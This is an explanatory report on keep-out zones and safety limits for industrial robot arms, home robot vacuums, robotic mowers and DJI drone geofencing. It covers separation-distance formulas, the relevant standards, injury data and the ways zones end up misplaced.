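Brooks Automation, a maker of small robot arms, lets users define up to ten zones per robot. If the tool enters a keep-out zone or leaves a stay-within zone, the controller cuts the motor power and halts the arm. The company warns in its manual that these zones do not meet Category 3, the design standard that calls for fail-safe redundant logic. Without that redundancy, a single fault in the check could let the arm cross a zone boundary with no warning to the operator.

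Brooks does build redundancy into its speed-restriction zones. One type limits the tool's downward speed, to avoid trapping a hand against a table, and another limits horizontal speed. Both default to 200 mm/s. Because of the redundant calculation, these zones must be boxes aligned with the robot's axes, whereas ordinary zones can also be cylinders, spheres or rotated boxes. Brooks calls the speed-restriction zones "certified", although its undated manual describes the Category 3 certification as still in progress. The arm may still enter these zones as long as it moves slowly enough.

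In a Category 3 system, a single fault must not disable the safety function, and the system should detect the fault, where reasonably practicable, by the time the function is next needed. ABB claims Category 3 and performance level d (PL d) for SafeMove. Performance levels grade reliability from a to e, and level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous operation. FANUC's *Safety functions for robots* gives the same category and level for its position check.

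| Function | What it checks | Redundant | Status according to the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks keep-out and stay-within zones | Tool position | No | Uncertified |
| Brooks speed-restriction zones | Tool speed inside a box | Yes | Certification in progress |
| ABB SafeMove | Position and speed | Yes | Category 3, PL d, with outside certification |
| FANUC position check | Position | Yes | Category 3, PL d |

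These ratings cover the machinery that enforces a limit, but not whether the engineer put the limit in the right place. ABB therefore requires users to validate every configuration and warns against relying on an untested one for personal safety.

### Detecting people

The simplest sensor for the open side of the cell is a light curtain, a row of parallel beams across the opening. When a person interrupts a beam, the robot stops. A laser scanner usually sweeps a beam across a horizontal plane at about shin height. It measures the distance to whatever the beam hits, so the engineer can define areas of almost any shape on the floor. Three-dimensional cameras can also detect a head or an outstretched arm, but they need a clear view and more computation. The sensor and its connection to the robot must also be safety-rated, because the whole system is only as reliable as its least reliable part.

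With a scanner, engineers often define two areas, a protective field close to the robot and a warning field around it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a cell of this type. The robot runs at its normal speed while the warning field is empty. As a person walks through the warning field, its permitted speed falls in a straight line with the distance, and it reaches zero at the edge of the protective field:

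permitted speed = normal speed × (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

Here d is the distance between the person and the robot, d₀ the boundary of the protective field and d₁ the outer boundary of the warning field. If d₀ is 1.85 m and d₁ is 3.85 m, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 2.85 m away.

This is one form of speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot has to keep enough distance from a person to stop before contact.

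### The protective separation distance

The minimum distance is the protective separation distance. Its usual formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on robots that share a workspace with people:

S = vₕ × (Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣ × Tᵣ + B + C + Zₕ + Zᵣ

The first term is the distance a person covers at speed vₕ during the system's reaction time Tᵣ and the robot's braking time Tₛ. The next two are the robot's reaction distance at speed vᵣ and its braking distance B, as in the safety margin. C is the intrusion allowance, the distance that part of a body can reach past the sensor before the sensor detects it. Zₕ and Zᵣ are the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

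Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 s and the arm then takes 0.3 s to stop. The intrusion allowance is 0.85 m, and the position errors are 0.10 m for the person and 0.01 m for the robot:

S = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.85 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 1.85 m

Most of this distance comes from the person's walking and the intrusion allowance, and only 0.25 m comes from the robot's own movement. For the courier robot in the warehouse, by contrast, the robot's speed was the main factor. The following table varies the arm's speed while keeping its deceleration the same.

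| Robot speed | Person's travel | Robot's travel | Allowances and errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 0.96 m | 1.27 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.09 m | 0.96 m | 1.45 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.96 m | 1.85 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.80 m | 0.96 m | 2.88 m |

Slowing the arm from 1 m/s to 0.25 m/s shortens the required distance by 0.58 m. Even an arm that barely moves needs 1.12 m, because the system still takes 0.1 s to react and the allowances still apply.

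The intrusion allowance depends on the sensor. The example follows the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards around machines, which uses 0.85 m for sensors too coarse to detect an arm. ISO revised the standard in 2024, so the example is only illustrative, and designers should take the allowance for their sensor from the current edition. Finer sensors need a smaller allowance. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the standard's formula for a light curtain as C = 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. For d = 30, the allowance is 128 mm, which would reduce the distance in the example from 1.85 m to about 1.13 m if nothing else changed.

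Designers can also get a short separation distance by assuming that people move slowly. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) tested an arm at close quarters with participants and assumed a human speed of 0.8 m/s, citing the size of the workspace. The robot moved at up to 0.3 m/s, and the intrusion allowance was 0.08 m because the sensing could register a hand. With steady braking, the published values give a separation distance of about 0.35 m. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the same arm would need 0.53 m. The lower speed may be reasonable when the person is seated at a bench, but not when the arm is beside an aisle.

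### Floor space and needless stops

If the opening of the example cell is 4 m wide and the arm can reach its edge, a protective field 1.85 m deep takes up 7.4 m² of the aisle. The robot stops if a person enters that area. If a safety-rated limit keeps the arm 0.5 m back from the opening, the field can begin 0.5 m further in, which frees 2 m² of floor.

The protective field has to be large enough for the worst case, so it also stops the robot in more common situations where stopping is unnecessary. For example, the robot stops when a worker walks along the aisle, parallel to the cell and 1.5 m from the opening, even if the arm is working at the machine on the far side, well out of reach. A fixed field also stops the robot at 1.85 m when the robot has already slowed to 0.25 m/s, although 1.27 m would be enough at that speed.

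The software can avoid some of these stops by recalculating the distance as the robot moves. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a system that places a sphere around each segment of the arm and recalculates its radius every 0.1 s. The spheres grow when the arm speeds up and shrink when it slows down, so a fast-moving wrist gets much more room than a nearly stationary base. Production took 11% longer than it would have without any interventions, which was a smaller delay than with a conventional system that adjusted speed by distance alone.

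This is useful evidence that the time lost to stops can be acceptable, but the 11% figure applies to one platform and its settings. A cell that people walk past all day will lose more time than one they visit once an hour.

The software can also predict how a stop would unfold. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses a safety filter that assumes the robot keeps its speed during the reaction time and then brakes evenly. The filter calculates the distance to the person at several moments during the stop, including the beginning, the end of the reaction time and when the robot comes to rest, and uses the smallest. The older method limits the robot's speed at each instant, assuming the person keeps approaching at a constant speed.

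A cheaper remedy is to move the fields or the work. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones* describes a cell in which a camera records where people stand and software turns the recordings into a heat map. If operators spend half the shift in the warning field because their bench is there, the robot runs slowly for half the shift. The software calculates the permitted speed and safety distance for the layout, proposes new fields and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and space. The heat map can help an engineer see where a field causes trouble, but the fact that nobody stood in a corner during the recording doesn't justify leaving it unprotected.

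### What the 2025 standard requires

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, who build the robots into working cells. New editions of both parts came out in 2025, and *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the 2011 editions.

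In the new edition, the required reliability of a robot's safety functions depends on its moving mass, force and speed. Class I covers arms with a moving mass of up to 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 N and a maximum speed of 250 mm/s. Their safety functions need only PL b, or the corresponding level on a second scale, SIL 1. Any arm that exceeds one of these limits is in Class II and needs PL d or SIL 2, which the 2011 edition required for all robots. The arm in the example is in Class II because it moves at 1 m/s.

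Programmed limits now count as full safety functions, whether they are fixed or dynamic, meaning they can change with the operating conditions. With dynamic limits, an integrator could let the arm use the whole cell while the aisle is empty and restrict it when someone approaches. The manufacturer must also protect the settings. When a user configures a safety function, the system calculates a number from the settings, called a checksum, which changes if a zone is later altered. Manufacturers must also assess whether an attacker could create a safety risk through the robot's network connection.

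Several requirements provide the numbers needed for the separation formula. Manufacturers must publish the response times of their safety functions. If a robot has no function that limits its stopping time or distance, the manufacturer must measure how it stops at 33%, 66% and 100% of its maximum speed, load and extension. A single figure would not show that a heavy part at full reach can take much longer to stop than an empty gripper close to the base.

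The largest change for integrators is that Part 2 now includes most of ISO/TS 15066, so the rules for people and robots in a shared space are in the main standard instead of a separate, informative document. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". A light arm that is safe beside a person when it carries a sponge may be dangerous when it carries a blade, so the integrator has to assess the whole application.

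Revised standards take time to reach factories. ABB's June 2025 manual still lists the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 among the standards SafeMove meets, and cells built before the revision will stay in use for years.

### Injuries and what the numbers can show

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths involving robots, found in a national database of workplace deaths. In 32 of them, the robot struck or otherwise touched the worker while moving under its own power, and 34 involved robots fixed in place. At least 24 of the workers died during maintenance. Where the records described the maintenance, most had been clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

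Nineteen of the deaths occurred in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. Robots became far more common over the same period, so the risk per robot may have fallen, but Layne had no count of exposed workers to check this. He also thinks his keyword search missed some deaths, because the database has no code for robots and some descriptions are short.

In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) identified 1,076 injury claims. About 85% led to no more than a week away from work. Claims fell by 51% over the twenty years, and the researchers suggest that better safety standards contributed. That is plausible, but they lacked reliable employee numbers and couldn't calculate claim rates. The data also leave out most of Ohio's largest employers, which tend to insure themselves, so a shift of robots towards those companies could account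 for some of the decline.

The Ohio data are not much use for comparing fenced and open cells. The claims include 336 injuries at robots without a cage and 150 at caged ones, but the other 590 can't be classified from their descriptions. Nobody knows how many hours people spent near each type, either. The researchers found that 76% of claims involved "collaborative" work, but they included applications such as welding and material handling under that heading, so the figure doesn't show that arms designed for close contact are more dangerous. Nearly a third of all claims came from overexertion or falls, which a keep-out zone or scanner would rarely have prevented.

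Suresh and colleagues also cite an analysis of US severe injury reports that found 77 robot-related incidents between 2015 and 2022. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. These figures don't distinguish cells with speed and separation monitoring from other cells, so they can't show how well it prevents injuries. They are more useful for showing the situations in which people get hurt.

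### How the protection fails

A light curtain detects a person crossing its beams, but not someone who is already inside the area. If the robot restarts as soon as the beams are clear, it restarts with the person beside it. Layne describes a death in which a moulding machine began its cycle while a worker stood on top of the robot looking for tools. Another worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated. In a third case, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck the worker.

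The 2025 standard includes a restart interlock, which keeps the robot from resuming until someone deliberately resets it. This works only if the person at the reset button can see the whole cell. For maintenance, switching off the power and locking the switch is more reliable, because nobody else can turn it back on. But a jam often takes a minute to clear and a full shutdown takes longer, so workers have a reason to skip the shutdown.

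A scanner at shin height can't detect a person behind a pallet, or a worker who leans over a table with both feet outside the field. The arm can also injure someone in a place nobody thought was dangerous. The CDC (1985), the US public health agency, reported an early death at a pinch point between the moving back of a robot and a fixed pole. Neither the operator nor the other workers seemed to have recognised the hazard. A limit that checks only the tool's position would not have restricted the movement of the robot's back.

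**The tool or workpiece reaches too far.** The arm in the earlier calculation had 0.19 m to spare. If its gripper picks up a bar that extends 0.3 m beyond the tool point in line with the last segment, the far end of the bar is at y = 1.27 m, 7 cm outside the stay-in region. Software that checks only the tool point still reports 0.19 m of clearance. Brooks's zones check only the tool point, and its manual stresses that users must set that point correctly. FANUC's system can use a user-defined model of the tool, and ABB's most extensive version supports 16 tools, with a safety-rated connection to supervise which one is in use. All of this depends on someone updating the model when the factory starts making a longer part.

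**A zone can be defined but not enforced.** In *Activating Safemove Safe Zone*, a thread on ABB's user forum, a user describes drawing a zone, loading it onto the controller, and validating and locking the configuration. The robot still drove out of the permitted area because the user hadn't switched on the function that checks the tool's position against the zone. This is only one anecdote, but it shows why validation should include driving the arm into the boundary, which is how this user found the mistake.

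A robot cell's original risk assessment becomes outdated when a company moves a table, raises the robot's speed to meet a deadline or fits a heavier gripper. The 2025 standard expands the list of tasks that an integrator must consider from 10 to 22, including changes to the application and reinstallation. A cell can also change unintentionally as brakes wear and sensors get dirty.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example of how such changes add up. The reaction time increases by 60 ms, the braking deceleration falls to 1.2 m/s², and the sensor uncertainty grows by 0.10 m. Together, these changes increase the required distance by 0.956 m, to about 2.86 m. Weaker braking causes 0.70 m of the increase, partly because the person keeps walking while the robot takes longer to stop. A protective field that was right on the first day would now be almost a metre too short,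 but the robot would appear to work as before. Regular brake tests can reveal the problem if someone compares the results with the values used to set the original field.

The distance is harder to calculate for robots that walk. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* places a light curtain in front of a humanoid, whose stopping time depends on its balance and on where it is in its stride. The robot can also walk towards the curtain while a person approaches from the other side. The designers limited its speed and route, used the longest stopping time they had measured, and do not claim that the resulting distance is certified.

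## Home and service robots: keep-out zones drawn on a map

Unlike a factory arm, a robot vacuum has no fixed base, so it has to estimate its position as it drives around a home. Its keep-out zones are only as accurate as that estimate. Usually an untrained householder sets the zones on a phone and can check them only by watching the robot.

iRobot's *What are Keep-Out Zones?*, a help page from the maker of the Roomba vacuum, recommends the zones for pet bowls, clutter and other places where the robot has trouble. Suppose a dog's water bowl stands in a kitchen, 8 m from the robot's charging dock, and the owner wants the robot to stop knocking it over.

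### From the finger to the wheels

The robot must make a map before the owner can draw keep-out zones on it. On its first trips, it uses the turning of its wheels to estimate how far it has driven, and a laser scanner or a camera to measure the distance to walls and furniture. Wheels slip on rugs, so an estimate based on them alone gets steadily worse. The software corrects the estimate by matching each new scan with the map it has made so far, then adds any new walls to the map. Engineers call this simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM.

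On later trips, the robot only has to find its place on the finished map. A common method, Monte Carlo localisation, starts with many guesses about the robot's position and heading. For each guess, the software calculates what the scanner should measure from there and compares this with the actual scan. It drops the guesses that fit badly and makes new ones close to those that fit well, so the guesses gather around one position.

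In the iRobot app, the owner marks a keep-out zone by adding a rectangle to the map. If the phone shows a 12 m home across 12 cm of screen, each millimetre of screen covers 10 cm of floor, so a corner placed 3 mm off on the screen is 30 cm off on the floor. Zooming in reduces this error. The zone also applies to later runs, whether the owner starts the robot from the phone, by voice or with the button on top. If the robot repeatedly gets stuck in one place, the app suggests a zone there.

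The software then has to turn the rectangle into something the planner can use. Nav2's keepout function is an open implementation of this step. It stores the zones on a separate grid, called a mask, and a short configuration message specifies how to convert the mask's values into costs. With 5 cm cells, a 1 m square around the bowl fills 400 cells, which the keepout filter copies into the costmap. If the user has added an inflation layer, the extra cost around the zone falls off exponentially with the distance d, starting at the robot's own radius r:

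cost = 252 × e^(−k × (d − r))

The constant k sets how quickly the cost falls. Chae and colleagues used k = 3 for a robot with a radius of 0.65 m and a band 1.3 m wide, which gives a cost of 88 at 1 m from the zone and 36 at the outer edge of the band. The planner adds up the costs along possible routes and picks the one with the lowest total, so the robot stays well away from the zone where there is room and passes closer where there isn't. The driving software then turns the chosen route into wheel speeds.

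Chae and colleagues compared Nav2's filter with their own keepout layer in a simulated factory. They ran each version five times, restarting the simulator, the robot and the navigation software for each run. The two costmaps matched in all 45,384 cells they sampled in and around the zone, and the robot's travel distances and times were similar. This is good evidence that software can reliably turn a zone into blocked cells. The simulation used a fixed map, so it didn't test what happens when someone rearranges the room.

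Many service robots also use areas drawn on a map for other purposes. *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* describes a mask that sends a signal when the robot enters an area, and other software can use that signal as a trigger. *Types of Zone*, a guide from the mobile robot maker Anscer, describes some zones that make the robot flash its lights or sound a buzzer.

Humanoid robots now have polygon zones as well. *ForbiddenArea*, in the software documentation of the humanoid maker Fourier (FFTAI), defines a polygon "that the robot must not enter". Its example is a 2 m square on one floor of a building, with all four corners at floor height. Such a polygon can keep a humanoid's feet out of an area, but the robot's arms may still be able to reach over the edge.

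### Better ways to draw

Dennis Sprute and his colleagues at Bielefeld University of Applied Sciences objected to drawing on the map because the user has to match points on the map with points in the room, which is hard on a bare floor. They developed ways to mark the boundary in the room itself and called the result a virtual border.

Sprute, Rasch and colleagues (2017) describe their first version in *A Framework for Interactive Teaching of Virtual Borders to Mobile Robots*. The user walks around the area carrying a 10 cm cube with a printed marker on each side. The robot uses its camera to follow the cube, and the robot's path becomes the boundary. The user then turns the robot to face the side it must stay out of. The researchers tested ten boundaries, each 4 to 13 m long, five times each in a small lab. Runs took 59 to 176 seconds, and the average accuracy was 97.9%.

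That figure is flattering, because it counts every cell on the map, including all the floor that the user never meant to change. For their next paper, the researchers compared only the zones themselves:

overlap = area in both zones / area in either zone

On this measure, the accuracy of the marker method fell to 86.6%. Both figures can describe similar drawings. Suppose the correct zone covers 2.5 m² and the user's zone covers all of it plus another 0.4 m². The overlap is 2.5 / 2.9, or 86%. But the extra 0.4 m² is only 1.9% of the floor of the lab, which measured 6.1 by 3.5 m, so the accuracy over the whole map is 98%.

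Two other methods followed. *This Far, No Further* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2017) replaced the cube with a laser pointer, and the robot followed the red spot on the floor. *Virtual Borders* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2017) used an augmented-reality tablet that drew the boundary over a camera view of the room. The user tapped points on the floor in this view and could see mistakes immediately. Fifteen people without robotics experience, aged 16 to 56, used all three methods to close off a carpet measuring 2 by 1.25 m. Another user, who had practised, drew the ten lab boundaries five times with each method.

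| Method | Overlap, 15 new users | Time, new users | Overlap, practised user | Time, practised user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker cube | 65.5% | 129 s | 86.6% | 85 s |
| Laser pointer | 66.4% | 112 s | 84.6% | 79 s |
| Augmented-reality tablet | 68.5% | 40 s | 85.3% | 27 s |

The tablet was about three times as fast because the user didn't have to wait for a robot to drive along the boundary, but it was not significantly more accurate. The laser-pointer paper reports the same carpet, ages and average times for its 15 participants. They were probably the same people, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation.

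An overlap of about 66% is poor for a carpet. It would result from a rectangle drawn 18 cm too far out on every side, or 14 cm too far in. Both errors give the same overlap score, but a rectangle that is too big leaves a strip of floor dirty, while one that is too small lets the robot drive onto the carpet. For a hazard, it would be more useful to measure how far the protected object sticks out of the zone at its worst point.

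*Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in a Smart Home Environment* describes an attempt to speed up the laser pointer method by adding three ceiling cameras, a display and voice commands. Fifteen participants drew a line to close off a room, a polygon around a carpet and a curve around a dirty corner. They finished 2.2 to 2.8 times as fast as when only the robot's camera could see the laser spot. With the ceiling cameras, the median overlap was 97% for the room, 86% for the carpet and 88% for the corner. A hidden operator carried out the voice commands, so the experiment didn't test speech recognition.

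The participants succeeded in 91.1% of runs with either method. In the eight failed runs, they had drawn the line properly but made a mistake in the last step, when they had to point to the side the robot should avoid. The software blocks every cell it can reach from that point without crossing the line, so a wrong point can lock the robot in the bathroom instead of keeping it out. A rectangle in an app avoids this problem as long as the inside is always the forbidden part.

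It is less clear that marking a zone in the room works better than drawing it on the map. *A Study on Different User Interfaces for Teaching Virtual Borders* (2019) tested the cube, the laser pointer, the tablet and a graphical interface with 25 participants, and the tablet gave the best overall results. But Sprute (2020) concluded in his dissertation that the laser pointer was not significantly better than sketching on the map. The advantage seems to come more from seeing the zone in place than from pointing at the floor.

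People also draw larger zones when they don't trust the method. In *Effects of Interfaces on Human-Robot Trust*, Hudspeth, Balali and colleagues asked 30 people, most of them students, to protect a fragile object on a rickety table by marking a zone with plastic cones, on a map or with augmented reality on a phone. The zones averaged 1.92 m² on the map, 1.19 m² with the cones and 1.15 m² with the phone. When people in a pilot study marked the same region, all three methods gave areas within about 4% of each other, so the larger map zones probably reflect caution rather than inaccurate drawing. Only about ten people used each method for this task.

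When Hudspeth and colleagues let participants choose how to check their zone, 73% chose to watch the robot drive around it, and only 3% chose to see it shaded on the map. This seems sensible, because a shaded map shows only that the software received the drawing, while a test drive also checks the robot's position estimate and its route. Oddly, people who received feedback often placed the fragile objects more cautiously than those who received none. The researchers suggest the offer of a check made people think the robot might fail.

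In *Learning Spatial Representation for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration in Joint Manual Tasks*, Zamani, Beik Mohammadi and colleagues at the University of Hamburg combined drawing with speech to direct a robot arm that fetches tangram pieces on a shared table. A ceiling camera finds the user's hand by its colour, and the system takes the point furthest from the hand's centre as the fingertip. The user circles an area with an outstretched finger and says what it is for, such as building the puzzle. The software gives the instruction a value between 0 (no restriction) and 1 (fully restricted), and the arm's planner treats restricted areas as solid obstacles. The user can also mark an area where the arm should hand over the pieces, or say "Not there!" to restrict the arm's current location.

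The arm may pass through semi-restricted areas if it has to, but it must not put anything down there. If the arm can't do its task without breaking an instruction, the design relaxes the most weakly worded instructions first. This rule is questionable for safety because a polite request would give less protection than a blunt one about the same hazard. Zamani and colleagues present early results without a user study, so it is unclear how accurately people can draw this way or how often the software would misclassify their tone.

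### Why zones end up in the wrong place

A drawn zone can be correct on the day the owner draws it and wrong a month later. One cause is a change in the map. If the software rotates the walls and the zones together, no harm is done, because the robot finds its position from the walls. The trouble starts if the robot makes a new map at a slightly different angle and the zone keeps its old coordinates. The zone is then out of place by:

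displacement = 2 × distance × sin(angle / 2)

The distance is measured from the point the map has rotated around. If that point is the dock, 8 m from the zone around the dog's bowl, a rotation of 2° moves the zone by 2 × 8 × sin 1°, or 0.28 m.

| Distance from the centre of rotation | 1° rotation | 2° rotation | 5° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.03 m | 0.07 m | 0.17 m |
| 4 m | 0.07 m | 0.14 m | 0.35 m |
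| 8 m | 0.14 m | 0.28 m | 0.70 m |
| 12 m | 0.21 m | 0.42 m | 1.05 m |

Suppose the bowl is 30 cm wide and stands in the middle of a 1 m square keep-out zone, with 35 cm to spare on each side. A sideways shift of 28 cm leaves only 7 cm on one side. If the planner keeps only the robot's centre out of the zone, as Nav2 can do without inflation, a vacuum with a radius of 17 cm will hit the bowl. A 5° rotation puts the bowl entirely outside the zone.

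Sprute and colleagues found this kind of error in their tablet tests. Someone had to align the tablet's coordinates with the robot's map by hand, and a slight mistake rotated the zones in every test map. They considered this step unsuitable for ordinary users and proposed automating it.

Larger errors, which a wider zone can't compensate for, occur when the localisation software places the robot in the wrong part of the map. If the owner carries the vacuum to another bedroom of similar size, scans from the two rooms may look much the same, and the software can settle on the wrong room. Every zone is then metres away from where it should be until the sensors detect something that doesn't match the map.

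Older products avoid the problem by marking the boundary in the room itself. A robot can detect a magnetic strip on the floor, or an infrared beam from a small beacon, even if it cannot locate itself. Sprute and colleagues object that strips are intrusive and that beacons need power and can block only a straight line. However, a straight line is often enough for a single doorway.

**The hazard moves.** If the owner moves the bowl, the zone stays where it was, as a warehouse zone does when unloading moves to another bay. The same can happen when the app suggests a zone because the robot kept getting stuck on a pile of shoes, and the shoes are later moved.

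Boston Dynamics' *Hazard Avoidance*, a programming guide for the company's four-legged robot Spot, describes hazards that expire instead of zones drawn on a map. A program reports each hazard to the robot and must keep renewing the report. Boston Dynamics recommends two to ten reports per second for as long as the hazard is there. The hazard therefore expires once someone has cleaned up a spill, but it also expires if the camera loses sight of the spill for too long. A program can also report an area as good to walk on, which deletes earlier hazards there, so a program that mistakes a wet floor for a dry one can remove a correct warning. Drawn zones work better than expiring hazards unless the thing to avoid moves often.

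**The user draws too tightly.** Drawing errors add to map errors. If the owner draws the boundary 14 cm too far in, as in the carpet example, and the map rotates by 2°, the bowl needs 42 cm of space on the affected side but has only 35 cm. If the planner ignores the robot's body, the bowl needs another 17 cm. To protect a 30 cm bowl, the zone should then be about 1.5 m across, which would take up a large part of many kitchens.

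### Wires and satellites on the lawn

Some robotic mowers have a physical boundary, while others have a stored one. According to Feininger's *5 Common Problems With Robotic Lawn Mowers* (2026), a typical mower needs a wire around the edge of the lawn. The dock sends a current through the wire, and the mower senses the magnetic field, which points in opposite directions on the two sides of the wire. To protect a flower bed, the installer runs the wire out to the bed, around it and back along the same path. The fields of the two parallel stretches cancel out, so the mower can drive over them.

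A satellite-guided mower follows a boundary stored as coordinates. Ordinary satellite positioning can be several metres out, so these mowers usually correct their position using a fixed reference antenna in the garden or data from a network. Under an open sky, this reduces the error to a few centimetres.

A boundary wire stays where the installer put it, and the mower can detect it without knowing its own position. If a spade cuts the wire, the signal disappears everywhere and a well-designed mower stops, so the owner notices the failure. However, changing the boundary means digging up the wire. Feininger adds that a driveway can split a lawn into two areas, and that most mowers can't cross between them, although some newer models can.

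The owner can change a satellite boundary in an app in seconds, but its errors are harder to notice. Trees and walls block some signals and reflect others, so the position is often least reliable at the edge of the garden, where accuracy matters most. The mower should stop when its estimated accuracy gets too low, but a reflected signal can produce a wrong position that seems accurate. If someone knocks the reference antenna 0.5 m sideways and the system still assumes the old location, the entire boundary shifts by 0.5 m, just as an indoor keep-out zone moves when its map shifts.

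Owners often complain that mowers get lost or stuck, according to Feininger, but these complaints don't show whether mowers guided by a wire or by a stored line cross their boundaries more often. A fair test would drive both types repeatedly along the same hedge and measure how far each strayed beyond the line. Beside a pond or a busy road, a wire or a real fence seems safer, because a stored line depends on a good signal where crossing it is most dangerous.

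### When a zone blocks the only route

A large zone protects the bowl but can also cut the robot off from the rest of the home. The planner needs room for the robot's whole body, so a gap that looks open on the map may be too narrow. The simulated robot that Chae and colleagues used was 1.3 m wide, so it couldn't get through a 2 m corridor that a zone had narrowed to 1.2 m.

Some zones are soft, meaning that the robot tries to avoid them but may still enter. Anscer has a restricted zone, which the robot must always avoid when driving itself, and a "no-plan zone", which it may cross only if it has no other route. Boston Dynamics offers a similar choice for Spot and warns about both options. Too many strict hazards can leave the robot with no path or unable to move. Hazards that only add a penalty never stop the robot from reaching its destination, but they may not keep it out.

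Keep-out zones are more complicated for legged robots, which can step over things. Spot's programmer can let the robot step over a cable on the floor but not on it. Around a ladder, the programmer can keep the robot's whole body out of the area.

If the robot gives up, the user needs to know why. A message that it can't reach the bedroom is of little use to an owner who has forgotten the zone they drew in the hallway six months ago. Li, Siva and colleagues (2023), in *Failure Explanation in Privacy-Sensitive Contexts*, propose that the robot draw the obstruction on the map. Their system treats the space around people as forbidden when the robot might overhear a conversation or see a medical procedure. The size of each region depends on the situation, and people can't see its edge, so they may not realise why the robot refuses an order.

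Many planners try out random positions and connect those that the robot can move between. If such a planner finds no route, it can't tell whether none exists or whether it just hasn't searched long enough. The system by Li and colleagues therefore looks for a route and for a proof of impossibility at the same time:

1. It sorts the free positions it has tried into those that connect to the destination and those that don't.
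2. It trains a classifier to find a boundary between the two groups.
3. It turns this boundary into a closed polygon that separates the robot from its destination.
4. It checks that every edge of the polygon lies entirely within walls, furniture or forbidden regions.

If the check succeeds, the robot can't reach the destination without crossing something forbidden. The polygon also gives the user a good explanation. The user can't do much where it runs through a wall, but can see what to change where it runs through a privacy region or a keep-out zone.

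Li and colleagues tested the system in a simulated medical building. It assumes a robot that can move in any direction without turning first. The polygon shows only one barrier, so if two zones block the same hallway one behind the other, the user may remove the first and find the robot still blocked. In a home with few zones, an app could get a similar result with less computation by removing each zone in turn, planning again and reporting which removal opened a route. If no single removal helped, it would have to try pairs of zones.

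### Navigation aids, not safety functions

Boston Dynamics says that Spot's hazard avoidance "is not a safety system". A programmer might use it to keep the robot away from glass walls and thin wires, which its own sensors can miss, or from equipment that it could damage. But the robot avoids only the hazards that another program has reported, at the locations that program gave. Boston Dynamics tells users to check the coordinates and to watch how the robot behaves after they add a hazard.

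Some zones also stop applying when a person drives the robot. Anscer's zones work only in automatic operation, so in manual mode the robot can drive through any of them. On Spot, strict hazards still apply under remote control, but hazards that only add a penalty do not. A manual exception is useful because an operator may need to free a robot that is stuck inside a zone, but it also means that a zone around a fragile exhibit won't stop a careless operator from hitting the exhibit.

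For a keep-out zone to be safety-rated, the position estimate, the stored map and the link to the brakes would all have to tolerate a single fault. Unlike a factory arm, a robot vacuum may have no second position estimate to reveal that it has matched its scan to the wrong bedroom. For dangerous places, it is better to detect the danger itself. Robot vacuums commonly have sensors on the underside that detect a sudden drop and can stop the robot at the top of the stairs even if the map is wrong.

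## Drones and geofenced airspace

A drone cannot sense the edge of the airspace around an airport the way a robot vacuum senses the top of a staircase, because that edge exists only as coordinates. A temporary restriction may last only a few hours. Aviation authorities decide where drones may fly, but they have mostly let manufacturers decide whether to block drones from entering restricted areas. By one estimate, the Chinese company DJI has 90% of the world market for consumer drones. For more than a decade, its drones would not enter certain areas. In January 2025, DJI replaced these no-fly zones in the United States with warnings, including on drones that people already owned.

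### What DJI's no-fly zones did

DJI (2025) describes its geofencing system, GEO, as a voluntary safety feature introduced in 2013, when few countries had detailed rules for drones. The system's zones covered places such as airports, prisons and nuclear power plants. In 2015, the company also closed the Washington area to its drones after one crashed on the White House grounds.

Hunterbrook Media's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* describes how DJI's drones behaved around geofenced zones. Inside a zone, a drone would not take off. If it reached the boundary from outside, it slowed down and hovered. If it got in anyway, it landed automatically, and the pilot could steer it sideways but could not make it climb. Landing takes a drone out of the path of aircraft, but if the zone protects a runway or a prison yard, the drone may land there.

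In November 2015, DJI added temporary restrictions, such as those over forest fires, and let users unlock some zones themselves, as Fortune (2015) reported. Users first had to verify their account with a credit card, a debit card or a mobile phone number, which tied the flight to an identifiable person. To unlock other zones, they had to apply to DJI, whose staff reviewed each request before issuing a licence.

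DJI based its airport zones on Annex 14, an international standard for airport design, and these zones didn't always match the official maps of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's automated service, LAANC, can approve a flight near an airport instantly, but pilots with this approval still had to wait for DJI to unlock the drone. In Europe, according to benchmark.pl's *Drony DJI z nową funkcją w Europie. Współpraca z EASA*, some drones refused to take off from places outside any official zone. The opposite error, an official zone missing from the manufacturer's map, is more dangerous and harder to notice because the drone flies as usual.

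### How a drone stops at an invisible edge

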